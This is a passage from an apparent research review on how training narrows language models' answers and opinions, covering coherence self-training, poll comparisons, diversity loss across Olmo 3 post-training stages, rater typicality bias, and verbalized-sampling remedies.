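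The authors' texts contained simple arguments, so the model's texts did too. These arguments started from claims the model treated as true and sometimes reached a conclusion it had treated as false. Training on that conclusion then led the model to treat it as true. In diverse societies of 15 authors who left many of their beliefs unstated, the share of broken constraints fell from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. Further training on the authors' texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from the model's own reasoning and not just from more training.

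Betz and Richardson did not track the dissenters separately, but we can infer some effects from their set-up. In the example with Ana, Bea and Cleo, any consistent ranking must reject at least one majority judgement and agree with the lone author who dissented. Coherence can therefore favour a minority judgement, but only when the majority's judgements conflict with one another. Otherwise, the procedure works against the minority, because it starts from strong beliefs and keeps the texts the model finds most probable.

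The effect also depended on the number of rounds. Most models began overconfident, and self-training at first made them much less confident, often less than the vote shares justified. Confidence then rose again, and in some societies it ended above the vote shares. In those societies, the model gave the minority side of a typical statement less probability than its share of the authors. Betz and Richardson suggest that this may be justified, since reasoning through its beliefs can reasonably make a model more confident in them. That is plausible for statements about heights, but if the statements had been about values, making the model more consistent would have left a group of authors underrepresented.

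The experiment had no true ranking, so it can't show whether the models moved toward the truth. It also tested each statement by itself, so it doesn't show whether a model remembered which judgements belonged to the same author. In the theory of coherence, those links could let a close-knit minority win. The models that began with the most consistent beliefs changed the least, so a society with a consistent majority would probably have kept most of that majority's judgements.

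## Surveys of how narrow released models' opinions and answers are

Released models often give nearly the same answer every time, even when many answers would be acceptable. The forum post *training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3, when asked to pick a random weekday, says Wednesday about 80 percent of the time. Researchers measure this narrowness by comparing a model's answers to poll questions with people's answers, counting the different ideas in its replies to open questions, or comparing a base model with its later versions.

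### Comparisons with opinion polls

In a poll comparison, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question many times, or read the probability it gives each option, and compare the result with the share of people who chose each option. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made the method well known in 2023 with OpinionQA, the US survey data that Mahbub and colleagues later used. Santurkar's team found that the models of the time differed from American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

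*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) cites a 2025 comparison of 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries, which found that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews earlier work that found little variation in models' answers to the World Values Survey, and a bias that changed from topic to topic.

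Such results depend heavily on how researchers ask. According to the same review, the probabilities that instruction-tuned models assign to the answer options often don't match the answers they write out, and models react to changes in wording that don't affect people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) lets models answer freely instead of forcing a choice, then matches each answer to the survey's scale. But its main analysis uses each model's most common answer over repeated runs, which hides any variation in that model's answers.

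*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that some studies record only one answer to each question. One answer can show which way a model leans, but not how narrow its range of answers is. The paper also finds that earlier studies treated every question separately. Those studies therefore miss the links between opinions, which determine which minority views survive according to the theory of coherence.

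### Similar replies to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings, and scored the similarity of replies by the cosine between their embeddings. Replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, one model's replies to the same request averaged above 0.8. Replies from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

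But any two replies to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a typical score of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61 percent scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

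Counting ideas shows the narrowness of models' answers more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the replies, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4 percent. Some replies offered several metaphors. In replies from 43 of the models in the original study, a river appeared 90.2 percent of the time. However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

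Neither study measured how varied people's replies would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### The variety of factual claims

Claims about the world are closer to beliefs than metaphors are, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted them in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, split the replies into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated an effective number of claims for each topic, the exponential of the entropy. If a topic has a thousand distinct claims, this number is a thousand when they are all equally common and much lower when a few dominate.

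GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 claims per topic. The top 40 web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 19 percent more. Variety increased over about three years in every model family except Qwen. Models were more varied when they could consult search results, and larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

The count includes false claims as well as true ones, and smaller models make more mistakes, so errors may account for some of their extra variety. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that larger models memorise more, which narrows what they say about a topic. The rise over time helps minority views only if the added claims include them.

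Wright and colleagues also checked whose knowledge the models' claims reflected. For topics specific to eight countries, they matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims covered the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. These results concern only replies to English prompts, but they are what one would expect if a model favours the knowledge most common in its training text.

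### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its later versions can show when variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes this comparison for Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

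Two versions, Think and Instruct, were trained first to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Think reasons before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Six other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

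| | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, average | – | – | 93% |

Training the Think model to imitate answers from only two other models immediately removed most of its variety. The Instruct model started from that narrowed version of Think and was then trained to imitate answers from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40 percent of the lost variety. Preference training removed nearly all of that gain.

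The RL-Zero result may seem to favour reinforcement learning only because the training changed the model little. The RL-Zero versions got 50 to 61 percent of school maths problems right, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes, so losing it was an improvement. For example, a model that stops making mistakes on maths problems will vary less, because each problem has one correct answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers alone. By this measure, less than 10 percent of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, but 57 to 64 percent remained on maths problems and 83 percent on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format. Post-training therefore also made correct answers less varied.

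No such check is possible for contested values. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Unlike Instruct's answers, Think's still contradicted one another more often than they implied one another. Karouzos and colleagues caution that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, or whether Think's contradictions reflect different views or confusion.

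Karouzos and colleagues found that, on TruthfulQA, a majority vote among 16 answers was less accurate than the single most likely response for every model. They attribute this to models settling on the misconceptions that the questions test. If they are right, training on majority votes would reinforce those misconceptions over rare correct beliefs. ICM, which can use links between questions, did well on the same benchmark.

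How much variety disappears depends on the model and the measure. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures the share of questions on which all of a model's sampled answers fall into one group. In one family of models, the share rose from 0 percent in the base model to 1.5 percent after imitation training and 4.0 percent after preference training. The share was 28.5 percent for another model, Qwen3-14B. Earlier work cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) puts it at 40 to 79 percent on TruthfulQA after alignment. The low figures come from grouping answers by shared words, which may miss much of the loss, because Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording can hold steady or rise while variety of meaning falls.

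Models don't always lose variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts only the differences that matter for each task, and finds that this variety doesn't collapse during preference training and sometimes increases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' outputs are too varied.

### Raters who prefer typical text

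Preference training could narrow a model because raters prefer familiar text, a "typicality bias" that in theory sharpens the prior. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no preference for typical text.

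Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per piece of text, so it can't go directly into the formula for sharpening, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

Raters can't be the only cause, because much of the narrowing happens before preference training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that base models already have narrow defaults, which a few words in the prompt can bring out. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed "time is" with varied images. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, 87 percent of its completions compared time to a river. Given the same opening, two other base models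 compared time to a thief in 85 and 76 percent of completions.

Fortier and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor used the image the model already favoured, the image's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When it used the sixth most common image, the share ended between 1 and 12 percent. The model didn't learn comparisons with food, which it had never produced, from a single example. For the topic of time, the researchers had to repeat the food metaphor five to seven times before the model learned it.

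This small experiment on metaphors suggests an obstacle for minority views in self-training. Even if a search for coherence picks a rare answer as the right label, fine-tuning may teach that label less effectively than a common one. In a preliminary analysis by Fortier and colleagues, how often an image appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict which image the model would favour, so we can't infer a model's defaults from frequency in its corpus alone.

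### Recovering variety with a prompt

If a different prompt brings the missing answers back, post-training has narrowed the model's default answers without removing its ability to give others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several responses and their probabilities. They measured the variety of poems written by versions of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose training stages are public.

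| | Variety of poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After imitation, one poem at a time | 20.8% |
| After preference training, one poem at a time | 10.8% |
| After preference training, several poems with probabilities | about 30% |

The prompt raised variety from 24 to 67 percent of the base model's level. Some of the remaining gap may come from a real loss of ability, and some from incoherent text that only the base model writes.

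In another test, models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities instead, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large pretraining corpus, so the model still had the whole distribution. But a prompt like this restores the corpus's proportions, so a view that was rare in the training text would still be rare in the answers.

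Asking for probabilities as well as a list may add little. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes from a list 2.93, and jokes from a list with probabilities 3.01. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the correct ones when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 78 percent with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt.

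Schaeffer and colleagues got a more modest result by rewording requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the replies they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't restore the lost variety on its own, because variety stayed low when they stopped Think from reasoning before it answered. That result doesn't rule out other remedies, such as the prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried.

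Most of these tests use poems, jokes and lists of facts. For opinions, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) cites earlier work in which models produced diverse opinions when prompted to. But prompting may not always work, since Dierking and colleagues' models gradually lost that ability during training.

### Whose ratings count, and how to combine them

Ali and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects a model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Raters gave the same reply different scores in about 85 percent of cases, and men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did.

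The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These differences were statistically significant but small. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings mattered much more.

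| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The amount of data could explain part of the result, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many ratings as keeping one per reply. But the average also did much better than the first rater's rating, while a majority vote did hardly better. The amount of data can't explain the average's advantage, since the average and the first rater's rating both supply one rating per reply.

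The experiment shows that developers can make a model less toxic without discarding disagreement. It measured toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't show that any minority's views survived in the models. Dissenters can shift an average score, while a majority vote leaves them out, but an average still doesn't preserve their views.

Automatic graders may also be worse at scoring contested answers. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 replies, and compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched people's ratings less closely on replies that divided the raters. Part of that drop may be statistical, because replies that divide people tend to have middling average ratings, so there is less difference between them for any grader to detect.

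### How much of this comes from self-training

Olmo 3's answers narrowed most when it was trained to imitate other models' answers and during preference training, and neither stage selects answers for coherence. Developers who keep their training secret may combine human feedback, filtered text, other models' output and some self-training. We can't separate the effects of these methods by surveying the finished model, so we can't attribute its narrowness to coherence training.

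The surveys matter for the starting point of self-training. A majority vote among 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's score on school maths by 24 percentage points, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4, because its answers were already nearly identical. Majority-vote training that started from a model like Think would therefore have few minority answers to remove. Training that started from the base model could remove many more, including the wrong ones that the vote is meant to remove.
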